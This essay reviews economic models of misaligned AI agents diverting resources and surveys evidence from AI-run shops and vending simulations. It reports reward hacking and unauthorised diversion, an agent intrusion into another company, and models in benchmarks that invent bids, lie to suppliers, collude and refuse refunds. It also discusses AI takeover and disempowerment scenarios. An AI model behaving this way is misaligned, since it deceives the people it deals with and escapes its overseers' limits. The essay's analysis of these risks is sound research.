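Computing power that an AI agent spends on its own project earns nothing for the firm, so an agent that also cares about the firm's profit has a reason not to divert it. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, works out when prices strengthen that reason and when they don't.

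### The agent's choice

In Pinter's model, many identical firms each own *A* units of computing capacity and leave an AI agent in charge of it. The agent puts *a* units into useful work and diverts *b* units to an unauthorised task, so *A* = *a* + *b*. The owner then hires workers, who produce more when more computing goes to useful work. The owner knows what the agent wants but cannot dictate how it uses the capacity.

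The agent chooses b to maximise

J = m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the firm's profit, which depends on the computing left for useful work, and m is the fraction of profit that people expect to keep after a possible economy-wide loss. The last term, f(b), is a "proxy score", an apparent achievement that the agent values but the owner does not. Pinter gives the example of a coding agent that gets credit for passing a test without delivering working software.

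He assumes that f(b) = ψ log(1 + b/b₀). A higher ψ means that the agent cares more about the score, and b₀ controls how quickly extra diversion stops adding to it. An agent that diverts anything will do so until the last unit of computing is worth the same to it in either use:

m × Π_a = ψ/(b₀ + b)

The left side is the expected profit from one more unit of useful computing. The right side is the gain in proxy score from one more unit of diversion. If the left side is larger even when b is zero, the agent diverts nothing. So an agent can have a goal its owner would object to and never act on it, because useful work is worth more to the agent.

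Markets can restrain the agent in this way only if it cares about profit. Pinter suggests it might, because the firm's revenue pays for the agent's computing. If an agent put no weight on profit, the left side would be zero and no change in prices would restrain it.

### How wages discourage diversion

When all agents divert more, workers have less useful computing to work with, and firms want fewer of them at the current wage. The number of workers in the model is fixed, so wages fall until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful computing more profitable, so each agent gives up more profit if it diverts another unit, an effect Pinter calls price discipline.

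In his main illustration, 1 per cent more useful computing raises output by 0.2 per cent, and 1 per cent more labour raises it by 0.4 per cent. If useful computing fell by half in every firm, wages would fall by 13 per cent, and the profit from one more unit of useful computing would rise by 74 per cent. With wages unchanged, that profit would still rise by 59 per cent, because each firm's returns to computing diminish. Most of the restraint in this example would therefore exist without any change in prices, and the rest comes from workers being paid less.

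### Losses that hit everyone

Pinter also assumes that diversion by one firm's agent can hurt other firms. He cites the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his model, if agents divert X units in total, the probability of an economy-wide loss is q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. People keep a fraction ρ of their income if the loss happens, so the expected fraction they keep is m = 1 − q + ρq.

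A loss of income reduces the firm's profit but doesn't change the agent's proxy score. A coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if the firm's income collapses tomorrow. As a loss becomes more likely, diverting resources becomes more attractive to the agent relative to useful work, so it diverts more, which makes a loss even more likely.

Agents' expectations about diversion can then be self-fulfilling. Agents who expect little diversion elsewhere expect the firm to keep its profit, so they mostly do useful work. If they expect a lot of diversion, profit hardly seems worth pursuing, and they divert a lot themselves. In Pinter's illustration, three levels of diversion are self-fulfilling in this way. The last two rows of the table come from putting his parameters into the formulas above.

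| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Probability of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Fraction of profit people expect to keep | 86% | 18% | 2% |

The middle outcome is unstable because a small error in expectations grows as agents revise them, until diversion reaches the low or the high level. Without shared risk, there would be only one equilibrium, in which agents divert about 1.4 per cent.

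Small differences in the agents' goals can also have large effects. With everything else unchanged, agents divert nothing when ψ is below about 0.017, and only the high-diversion equilibrium remains when ψ is above about 0.027. In this example, a 60 per cent increase in how much agents care about their proxy score is enough to take the economy from no diversion to ruinous diversion.

These numbers are deliberately stark, with Pinter setting the common loss at 99 per cent of income. The feedback also depends on the agent's reward surviving the disaster. Pinter notes that the feedback disappears if the loss reduces the proxy score in the same proportion as profit. An agent that wanted computing power for a project lasting decades might have as much to lose from a collapse as its owner, so the feedback seems most relevant to short-sighted agents that pursue a score.

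### Parameters from AI models

Nobody has measured how much AI agents value a proxy score, so Pinter asked AI models for plausible figures. He collected twelve assessments, three under each of the labels Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. Each model imagined 10,000 software firms over one year and estimated how much computing their agents would divert, how likely a common loss would be if the agents diverted 10 per cent, and how much income would remain after it.

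With the models' central answers, agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of computing, and the yearly probability of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. Shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. Pinter also has a test that rules out a second equilibrium whenever

ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀)/(4(1 − γ)) < 1

where γ is the percentage by which output rises with 1 per cent more useful computing. The stark illustration gives about 1.7. The models' central answers give 0.02 or less, so shared risk would have to be some fifty times worse before the test stopped excluding the high-diversion outcome.

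This is weak evidence. Pinter himself says that low diversion was largely an input, because the models supplied it. The twelve answers are not independent, since the models were trained on much the same text, and AI models are a questionable source on how often AI agents misbehave. The pessimistic answers also included two scenarios, of the 36 the models proposed, that imply a common loss with probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter could also produce three equilibria by combining values from within one model's ranges.

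### Do owners buy too much AI?

Economists usually trust competitive markets because of the first welfare theorem, under which, given certain conditions, nobody can be made better off in a market equilibrium without making someone else worse off. *Post-AGI Economies* proves a version for economies with AI agents. It holds only if owners bear the full cost of any gap between their agents' aims and their own, or if rules deal with that cost in some other way. In Pinter's model, an owner loses the profit her own agent throws away but doesn't bear the cost of the risk it creates for other firms.

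In an economy with one sector, owners buy too much AI capacity. When they all expand, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages agents to divert resources. The extra diversion raises the probability of a common loss, which harms people directly and encourages agents to divert even more. No single owner takes these effects into account. In Pinter's example, each owner installs 1 unit of capacity, but people would be best off with 0.86. Owners buy too much at the stable equilibria and too little at the unstable middle one.

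With two sectors, owners can buy too little AI capacity. Suppose one sector makes software and the other makes devices that run it. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software becomes relatively scarce, so its price rises. The software agents then give up more profit when they divert computing, so they return some of it to useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61 per cent of capacity in the first sector and only 0.25 per cent in the second. An extra unit of capacity in the second sector reduces total diversion by 0.02 units, while an extra unit in the first raises it by 0.63.

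Whether a tax on AI capacity helps or hurts therefore depends on which sector it falls on. In the same example, a small tax on the first sector raises human welfare, a tax on the second lowers it, and an equal tax on both raises it. Expanding the second sector improved welfare in 25 of the 27 parameter combinations Pinter tried. This exception to overinvestment disappears if buyers can easily replace one good with the other, because scarcity then raises the price too little.

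Pinter finds that if every owner pays for more verification, agents divert less, firms produce more and wages rise. Higher wages then make useful work less profitable, which undoes part of the gain. Pinter also finds that without shared risk, owners would spend slightly too much on verification, but that people would be better off if owners moved some money from buying AI capacity to checking the capacity they had.

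The analysis so far assumes that each agent is too small to affect wages or risk. If one developer's system controlled agents at many firms, it would take both into account. Diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which is a reason to divert more, but it also endangers their income, which is a reason to divert less. Pinter finds that concentrated control can raise or lower diversion, depending on which effect is larger. Owners could also switch to a rival's model with a better record, but he leaves this for later work.

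### When a leak outruns growth

Prices do nothing to restrain the agents in Catalini and colleagues' model. Wasted resources instead depend on how much agents do, how much of it people check and how well aligned the agents are:

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

L is the work that AI agents do, s is the share of it that people can affordably verify, and τ is alignment on a scale from 0 to 1. If either s or τ equals 1, nothing leaks. The leak then comes out of the money available for new capital. Each year, the capital stock K changes by

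Y − C − X − δK

where Y is output, C is human consumption and δK is wear and tear.

Suppose that agents do $100 billion of work a year, people can check 60 per cent of it, and alignment is 0.9. The agents divert 0.1 × 0.4 × $100 billion, or $4 billion. If output is $300 billion, consumption $240 billion and wear $40 billion, capital grows by the remaining $16 billion. Some years later, agents do $200 billion of work, people can check only 40 per cent of it, and alignment has fallen to 0.8. The agents now divert $24 billion. If output, consumption and wear have each risen by a fifth, output exceeds consumption and wear by the same $24 billion, so capital has stopped growing.

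Catalini and colleagues think s and τ will fall unless people invest in preventing it. They argue that human checking cannot keep up with automation, and they assume that alignment decays as the gap widens. If the leak grows faster than productivity, they expect a collapse that looks like a boom, because agents will keep producing code and transactions that pass every automated test.

When that would happen depends on the leak's initial size as well as on growth rates. A leak that starts at 0.01 per cent of output and grows by 10 per cent a year, while output grows by 3 per cent, takes about 105 years to reach 10 per cent of output. The leak cannot grow faster than the economy for ever. Once s and τ have both fallen to zero, it grows only as fast as the agents' work, which Catalini and colleagues assume is proportional to the capital stock. When capital shrinks, so does the number of agents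 consuming it, although the damage along the way could still be enormous.

Their X covers more than an AI agent's gains. It also includes software with a hidden security flaw and trading strategies that look safe until a crash, neither of which need benefit an agent. Whether X is a loss depends on a parameter in their measure of welfare. The parameter ranges from counting resources used by misaligned agents as worthless, which treats AI as a parasite, to counting them as fully as human consumption, which treats AI as humanity's successor. The agents save nothing in either case.

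### Does competition select selfish agents?

Firms keep the agents that perform well and replace the others, so competition could gradually change which goals agents have. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection works on anything that competes and varies, and that it tends to favour systems that pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

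*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) builds on this argument using three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI models plausibly meet all three, because developers train many versions, build new models from old ones, and run more copies of whatever sells.

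The word "selfish" can mislead here, because a trait that helps an AI spread doesn't have to harm anyone. A model can spread because it resists replacement, but also because it is honest and customers like it. In *The Selfish Machine*, two philosophers of science reply to Hendrycks that people choose which AI systems to copy and can choose docile and obedient ones. They compare this to domestication, in which breeders select for traits they want. They think it is unclear whether even a ruthless market would favour selfish AI, but agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

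The argument that markets restrain AI agents that divert resources is convincing for traits that buyers can see. Dog breeders can select against biting, for example, because they can tell which dogs bite. But if an AI agent diverts a little computing power in a way that its owner cannot detect, the owner will copy that trait along with the agent's better qualities, and may even prefer the agent if it is slightly more productive.

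*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models this detection problem with the self-copying machines that Hadfield and Koh describe. Each machine's software has a parameter h and puts the first h units of the machine's output into new machines of its own kind. The best case for people is h = 1, where each machine replaces itself and the rest of its output goes to consumers.

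Suppose that a coding error creates a machine with h equal to 1.01. If nothing stops it, the ratio of this variant to the others grows 2.7-fold after 100 generations and about 21,000-fold after 1,000. If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices prevent this, because machines that make too many machines sell cheaply, so firms use fewer of them and they die out.

If buyers have only a noisy signal of what each machine produces, prices don't stop small errors from spreading. Tiny changes in h are very hard to detect, so as an error gets smaller, its penalty shrinks much faster than its advantage. Suppose an error of size d has an advantage of d and a penalty of 50d². An error of 0.1 then has a penalty of 0.5, which exceeds its advantage, so the variant dies out. An error of 0.01 has a penalty of only 0.005, which is less than its advantage, so it spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that some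 small error always succeeds unless transparency is perfect, and that in the only stable equilibrium, machines make nothing but machines.

People in this model own the firms and all the electricity, and the machines own nothing, yet human consumption falls to zero. It is the clearest formal case of owners losing the benefit of what they still own. But the people in the model are very passive. No government limits the electricity that machines may use, no owner rewrites the software of machines already running, and nobody improves the signal as the problem gets worse. Software is also easy to copy exactly, so variation would have to come mostly from training new versions. The theorem shows which outcomes are stable but not how quickly they arrive, so the collapse could take ten years or ten thousand.

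### Rewards that reach aligned agents

Lo and Zhao (2026) reach a less bleak result in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* because their model lets people reward good behaviour. Families of AI systems compete by turning resources into more copies. A copy can spend everything on growth or give up a fraction c of its resources to do something useful for people, which the paper calls alignment. In each period, there is also a probability p that a shock, such as a power failure or a flaw in shared software, hits every copy in a family at once. People can restore copies after a shock and reward them in normal times.

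For alignment to survive, people have to specifically reward the AI copies that behaved well. If one family of AI systems makes people richer, and people then buy more AI of every kind, its selfish competitors gain as much as it does without giving up anything to help.

Let s be the probability that an aligned copy gets help, and 1 − s the probability that a self-directed copy gets it by mistake. Write r = 2s − 1, so r is 1 when people never make mistakes and 0 when they help at random. Let k be the AI's ability to repair itself, relative to people's ability to repair it. If people only restore copies after shocks, competition favours families that act in an aligned way this fraction of the time:

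f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)k/r

or zero if the answer is negative, and one if it is more than one. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. A family that keeps some copies in people's good books is more likely to survive a shock. The second term is the help that selfish copies get by mistake, and the third is the help that AI systems no longer need.

Suppose that shocks happen in 2 per cent of periods and alignment takes up 5 per cent of a copy's resources. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, competition favours aligned behaviour 40 per cent of the time. This falls to 28 per cent if targeting is 90 per cent accurate, and to zero if accuracy is below about 78 per cent. Even with perfect targeting, alignment disappears once AI systems can repair themselves about 41 per cent as well as people can.

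Rewards in normal times are much more powerful. If B is the reward as a fraction of what a copy normally earns, full alignment wins whenever rB is at least c. With 90 per cent accuracy and the same 5 per cent cost, a reward of 6.25 per cent is enough. Customers could supply that by paying a little extra for agents with a clean record, provided they could tell which agents had one. At 55 per cent accuracy, the reward would need to be 50 per cent.

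Ely and Szentes's result depends on perfect transparency and Lo and Zhao's does not, seemingly because the penalty shrinks differently in the two models. In Lo and Zhao's model, a family loses help in proportion to how often it behaves selfishly. If well-aimed rewards make up for what a family gives up by being aligned, it loses more than it gains from even a little selfishness. With smaller rewards or none, some selfishness can be advantageous, as in the example where competition favoured aligned behaviour only 40 per cent of the time. In Ely and Szentes's model, the penalty for a very small deviation nearly disappears. Real buyers could face either situation, since an audit that counts bad actions makes the penalty proportional, while one that reports only large discrepancies lets small ones through.

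Lo and Zhao doubt that people would keep checking which agents behave well. Checking takes time and benefits everyone, so each person would like others to do it. As AI systems multiply, the same amount of human help is also spread more thinly across them. Heavy penalties don't solve the problem, because when evaluation is imperfect they can favour agents that only look aligned. Competition may also favour too little alignment for people to survive. AI systems' dependence on people still offers some protection. If AI systems cannot recover from shocks on their own, a shrinking human population also shrinks the AI population, and under Lo and Zhao's assumptions people never die out completely.

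### Which models let AI systems hold wealth?

In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), the economist Anton Korinek drops the assumption that only people are economic actors. He imagines an observer from another galaxy who sees people and machines interacting and cannot tell which are in charge. In earlier slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2018), he proposes studying both as intelligent entities on the same terms, and asks what determines how they divide resources and whether a working economy needs people.

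On this view, the AI bookkeeper's $2 an hour is its income, and it spends all of it on electricity and chips, as a very poor person spends everything on food and rent. Conventional accounts would record it as the owner's costs. Treating the $2 as income lets us ask what happens if the AI ever earns more than its upkeep. UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a business school's account of Korinek's work, says that AI control of resources could lead to unprecedented prosperity for people and machines or to an existential race between them.

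| Model | Who holds the wealth | Are the AI's goals fixed? | What restrains the AI | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinter | People | Yes | The profit it gives up by diverting | Diversion only |
| Catalini and colleagues | People | No, alignment can decay | Human checking and work on alignment | Diversion and costly mistakes |
| Ely and Szentes | People | No, competition selects them | Prices, if buyers can read the software perfectly | Diversion into more machines |
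| Lo and Zhao | No property, but AI families accumulate copies | No, competition selects them | Human help aimed at aligned copies | Growth in the resources AI uses |
| Korinek | People and AI systems can both control resources | Not the focus | An open question | AI income and wealth |

The compounding model is the only one in which agents can save diverted money, but unlike the formal models in the table, it doesn't include prices. A rough calculation combining the two approaches assumes that all human wealth is AI capacity earning 10 per cent a year, and that agents keep the earnings of whatever they divert. If they divert 2 per cent of capacity, they gain 0.2 per cent of human wealth a year. If people also consume 2 per cent of their wealth a year, AI wealth would equal human wealth after about 113 years. At the lowest and highest central answers that Pinter got from AI models, 1.0 and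 6.6 per cent, it would take about 150 and 60 years respectively. A level of diversion that looks harmless in his model could therefore transfer most wealth to AI systems within a few generations, but only if the agents wanted to save what they diverted and their owners never took it back.

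## What has been observed so far?

Agents could accumulate wealth on that scale only if firms put them in charge of a large part of the world's capital. Large companies are adopting agents quickly, but there is much less evidence about which decisions those agents make.

In May and June 2026, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about AI at their organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 per cent.

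Agents are most common in IT, where 12 per cent of respondents report scaling them up, followed by knowledge management at 11 per cent and software engineering at 10 per cent, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Fewer than one in ten report scaling them up for strategy and corporate finance. Even that figure would overstate how many firms let an AI set strategy, because McKinsey counts as an agent any AI system that can plan and carry out several steps by itself. A system that gathers data for a budget would count even if a person makes every budget decision. According to *The Agentic Economy*, there are no comparable worldwide data yet on which tasks firms delegate or how often people override the AI.

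AI has replaced little labour so far at the organisations surveyed. Only 14 per cent of respondents whose organisations use AI said it had helped to shrink the workforce over the past year, though 32 per cent had expected this in the previous survey. Thirty-nine per cent expect workforce cuts in the coming year.

If AI agents gave firms a large advantage, it should eventually show up in growth or profits. Many more large firms now use agents at scale, but the share of survey respondents who credit AI with any of their organisation's operating profit is 37 per cent, about the same as last year. This is only weak evidence against a large advantage, because a firm that has to pass its savings on to customers gets no extra profit from them.

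About 6 per cent of survey respondents say that AI has had a significant impact and attribute at least 5 per cent of operating profit to it. In most functions, their companies are more than three times as likely as the others to be scaling up AI agents. They are also more likely to have rules for when a person must check AI output, so they have used more agents without giving up human review. The survey can't show that either practice caused the profits, because the group has only 92 members and well-managed companies might do both things anyway.

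### Letting an AI agent run a business

The clearest cases of AI agents setting prices and budgets are experiments by Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems. In 2025, it worked with Anthropic on a small shop in Anthropic's office, where a version of Claude named Claudius chose the stock and set the prices. At first, Claudius lost money, sold tungsten cubes far below cost and claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

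Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, and its instructions were to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weekly losses became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London. It was still tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of a little over $14,000 from the company's seven vending machines.

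Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests for discounts. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop started making money despite Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, the problem Catalini and colleagues warn about when one AI checks another.

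People had to save the business from some odd mistakes. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree on a price for onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Futurism reported that in a separate trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, an agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

Andon Labs' newer trials involve more money. In April 2026, it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop where an agent called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna also manages the human staff.

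Luna predicted a profit within three months. After four months it was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. It had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close temporarily. At the same rate of loss, the remaining $38,000 would last only about ten weeks, though part of the loss was probably the one-off cost of opening. Most owners would have to consider closing such a shop, but Andon Labs plans to keep it open for the full three years because it wants to find out what agents can and cannot do.

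The company's café in Stockholm has done no better. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and arranged electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Andon Labs blames some of these mistakes on the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, which makes Mona lose track of older orders.

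This evidence is about particular models, and models are improving quickly. Project Vend went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks in about half a year. Anthropic changed the tools and the model together, so it is hard to know which helped more.

### What agents do to make a profit

Vending-Bench 2, a simulation also built by Andon Labs, allows fairer comparisons between models. An agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000.

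TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a version of the vending test where agents compete with one another. That is about 18 per cent of the human estimate, but the comparison is rough because competition makes it harder to earn money.

Opus 5 achieved this result partly by inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with its rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. One of those rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested a minimum price to the other agents and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

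Results from other models are mixed on whether dishonesty pays. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less, though it seemed to avoid some tactics mainly because it expected the simulation to punish them. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company's GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Opus 4.7 with honest tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman is not a neutral source, but his example at least shows that we can't assume the most ruthless agent will win.

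The cheating in these simulations increased the business's bank balance. In a real company, shareholders would have gained the money that customers and suppliers lost, though they might have lost it again in lawsuits. These results are not an example of an agent cheating its owners, although an agent that cheats outsiders might do that too.

### Do any agents have money of their own?

Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and gives Luna the title of owner, but this description is marketing, because no AI system can legally own a shop in California. Luna spends from an account the founders filled, using a card they could presumably cancel. The founders also choose the AI model behind Luna, and they said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that they intend to replace it whenever a better one comes out. Even a human chief executive would struggle to build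 up power if others controlled the money and planned to replace them in this way.

Luna still has real discretion. In an interview with Sherwood News, it claimed to make the strategic decisions, with help from "a board of advisers" at Andon Labs. This is an AI system's description of its own job, but it fits the other reports on who chooses the products and prices. Claudius had less freedom. Anthropic gave it no way to make payments, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

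The Stockholm café is more informative about whether an agent could cover its costs from its earnings. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café has fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the AI model costs at least as much as the café takes in. Suppose nine customers spend $7 each and the model costs $63 to run. After paying $20 for ingredients, the café would have $43 left towards the cost of the model, and nothing for rent or wages.

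An agent in that position would gain little from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody else could empty, because it would have no savings to protect from its owner. Whoever sold it computing power would also stop supplying it when its money ran out. A busy café might easily cover the same computing bill, though, so the lack of customers matters as much as the price of computing.

### A simulated economy of agents

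Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, built an economy in which agents have to pay for their own computing. They ran 24 separate worlds, each with six agents that used models from either OpenAI's GPT family or DeepSeek. Every agent started with 38 units of "energy". It spent 3 units a day and another 0.08 each time it called its model, and it dropped out when it ran out. Agents could earn energy by solving the three cybersecurity puzzles offered each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. They could also send messages, give each other energy and elect a leader. Zhang and Shang did not tell them how to trade or whether to cooperate.

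In a preliminary world with no puzzles, the agents talked and held elections but never gave each other anything. In the 12 main worlds, where they had work to do, they made 86 transfers in total. Some kept a nearly bankrupt agent going for another day, and others were loans. Agents also traded votes for work. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for its support, won the election, gave the puzzles to others and later admitted breaking its promise.

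In half of the main worlds, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles. In the other half, the leader had no power and a program assigned the puzzles at random. Leaders with power gave themselves more of the puzzles, and energy became more unequally distributed, although there were fewer days when no one was assigned a puzzle. In this small economy, control led to wealth, even though leaders weren't instructed to use the office that way. The comparison includes six worlds of each kind, which is enough to suggest an effect but not to measure it precisely.

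The agents were much worse at supporting themselves. Zhang and Shang's totals for the 12 main worlds imply the following accounts.

| | Units of energy |
|---|---|
| Starting balances | 2,736 |
| Earned from puzzles | 944 |
| Daily charges | 2,373 |
| Charges for using the models | 1,468 |

The agents earned only about a quarter of the energy they used, and the rest came from the energy they started with. They had enough work available, since solving all three puzzles would have earned them 70 units a day, more than twice what six agents typically used. But they solved only 62 puzzles in total.

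To test whether agents cared about energy only because they could run out of it, Zhang and Shang removed every consequence of having a low balance. Transfers fell from 41 to 1 in matched worlds, but agents still competed to control the puzzles. This is a little worrying because it suggests that agents may compete for control over resources even when they don't need them. It could also mean that the models were imitating the elections and office politics in the text they learned from.

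No human owned anything in these worlds, so the experiment can't show whether agents would take wealth from people. The evidence on that comes from other tests and from training, where agents have used resources without authorization.

### Could AI developers afford to stop?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This roughly fits the argument about competition, because a developer that promises to pause when its rivals have not could permanently lose its lead.

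Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work later that year. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

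In September, OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions show that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks, even with close rivals, but not that it could stop for long. In the earlier example of a model that earns $500 million a month until a rival matches it, a two-week delay would cost about $250 million and a six-month delay $3 billion, as much as training the model.

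Both companies also faced outside pressure. A developer whose agents have just broken into another company has to think about lawsuits and regulators, so stopping may have cost less than carrying on. Their August pauses came at around the same time, which limited how far either could fall behind the other. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may even have made commercial sense, because customers have little use for an agent that ignores its limits.

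The change to Anthropic's pledge is also ambiguous. A company might drop a promise because it could not afford to keep it, or because it would rather decide when the time comes. Anthropic's pauses in August suggest it was still willing to stop some work without a general promise to do so.

Neither company stopped using agents to run parts of its own business, so the pauses are only indirect evidence about whether firms can refuse to delegate. A better test would be an industry in which some firms kept people in charge of major decisions for several years while their rivals delegated those decisions to agents. If the firms with human managers kept their customers and investors, then competition would leave them more choice than the argument assumes.

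## Why do economists and AI safety researchers disagree about whether owners would keep the returns?

In the trials so far, people held the bank accounts and chose which model to run, so they could overrule the AI agents. Economists who model an automated economy mostly assume that owners will keep this power and that courts will enforce their property rights. Many AI safety researchers think advanced AI would make both assumptions doubtful. The two groups can therefore disagree completely about who will benefit, even when they agree about how much machines will produce.

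### Mowshowitz's reply to Trammell and Patel

Trammell and Patel forecast that nearly all wealth will end up with the richest and most patient savers. In his reply, *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz agrees that this conclusion follows from their premises, which he calls "basic math", but objects that they leave the most doubtful premises unstated. Their forecast requires that the world continues to support human life, that people remain the main holders of capital, and that people can still make sensible decisions about it when machines think far better than they do. States must also respect private property on any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. The taxes that Trammell and Patel recommend also require a human government that can collect them.

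Mowshowitz doesn't see how such a world could come about, even if researchers solved every technical problem, including alignment. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, who compares relying on human property law against a superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, another researcher he quotes, says property has not historically survived changes this large. British peers are a partial counterexample, since they stayed rich through industrialisation and two world wars, though taxes took a lot of their wealth.

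Mowshowitz argues that it would be hard to keep AI systems from owning capital. They would struggle to do business if the law denied them property, but if it allowed them property they would end up with all the capital, because the best returns go to AI systems told to seek them. He also expects AI systems to agree at some point to seize human property while respecting one another's, just as groups that lost power but kept their wealth have often had it seized.

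The first two claims are weaker than they look. Andon Market's agent already does business without owning anything, and if an owner tells an AI to seek the best returns, the profits still belong to the owner. Agents would end up with all the capital only if some of them held assets themselves and earned higher returns than the agents working for people. The point about seizure is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on anyone's returns, only on AI systems having the power to take the wealth that people hold.

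Mowshowitz's default expectation depends on who holds power. If voters keep real control while inequality becomes extreme, he thinks they will tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. If voters lose control, whoever has taken it will decide what happens to the wealth, and he presumes that this would be "the AIs". If a small group of people keeps control instead, he expects them to share some of the wealth while protecting their own position. That last outcome is closest to the future Trammell and Patel describe, but the group's wealth would depend more on its control of AI than on property law.

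He took a similar view in an earlier post, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. In the scenario it describes, people voluntarily give AI systems more and more power, even after solving alignment, until AI systems control the future and a growing share of its resources. He thinks people probably wouldn't survive this for long.

Inequality between people worries Mowshowitz much less than a transfer of wealth to AI systems. He would accept someone else owning galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth, no longer aged, and could enjoy his life in peace. This also explains his impatience with the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggested funding redistribution by taxing things people would spend more on, such as health care and homes in the best locations. Mowshowitz replies that these taxes fall on people and not on AI systems, so they would speed up the transfer.

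Trammell and Patel have not answered him on AI ownership in their essay. In the notes they added in January 2026, they define full automation more precisely and respond to economists about taxing consumption. They did say in their original introduction, though, that they aimed only to explore what follows if Piketty's model is right about a world of capital-driven growth.

Trammell and Patel argue that ordinary people might still be able to demand a political say after their work had lost its value, because power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. They compare this to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now get from going to the gym, but they don't say what the political equivalent of a gym would be. Mowshowitz prefers Kulveit's view that people's share of the capacity for violence would fall to zero along with their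 share of capital, so threats would stop working. Trammell and Patel concede that a ruling elite with a robot army could suppress a revolution more easily, which makes their answer less reassuring.

### What economic models take for granted

Kulveit makes a more general criticism in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. He describes economic modelling as reducing a very complicated world to about ten numbers and a few equations. He thinks the mathematics is usually right, so most of what can go wrong is in choosing what to leave out.

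Economists usually leave out the enforcement of property rights. Kulveit points out that owning something often means that a state or company database has a row with your name on it. The row is worth something only while a government is able and willing to act on it. Assuming that property is secure in a world run by AI therefore also means assuming something about who governs that world.

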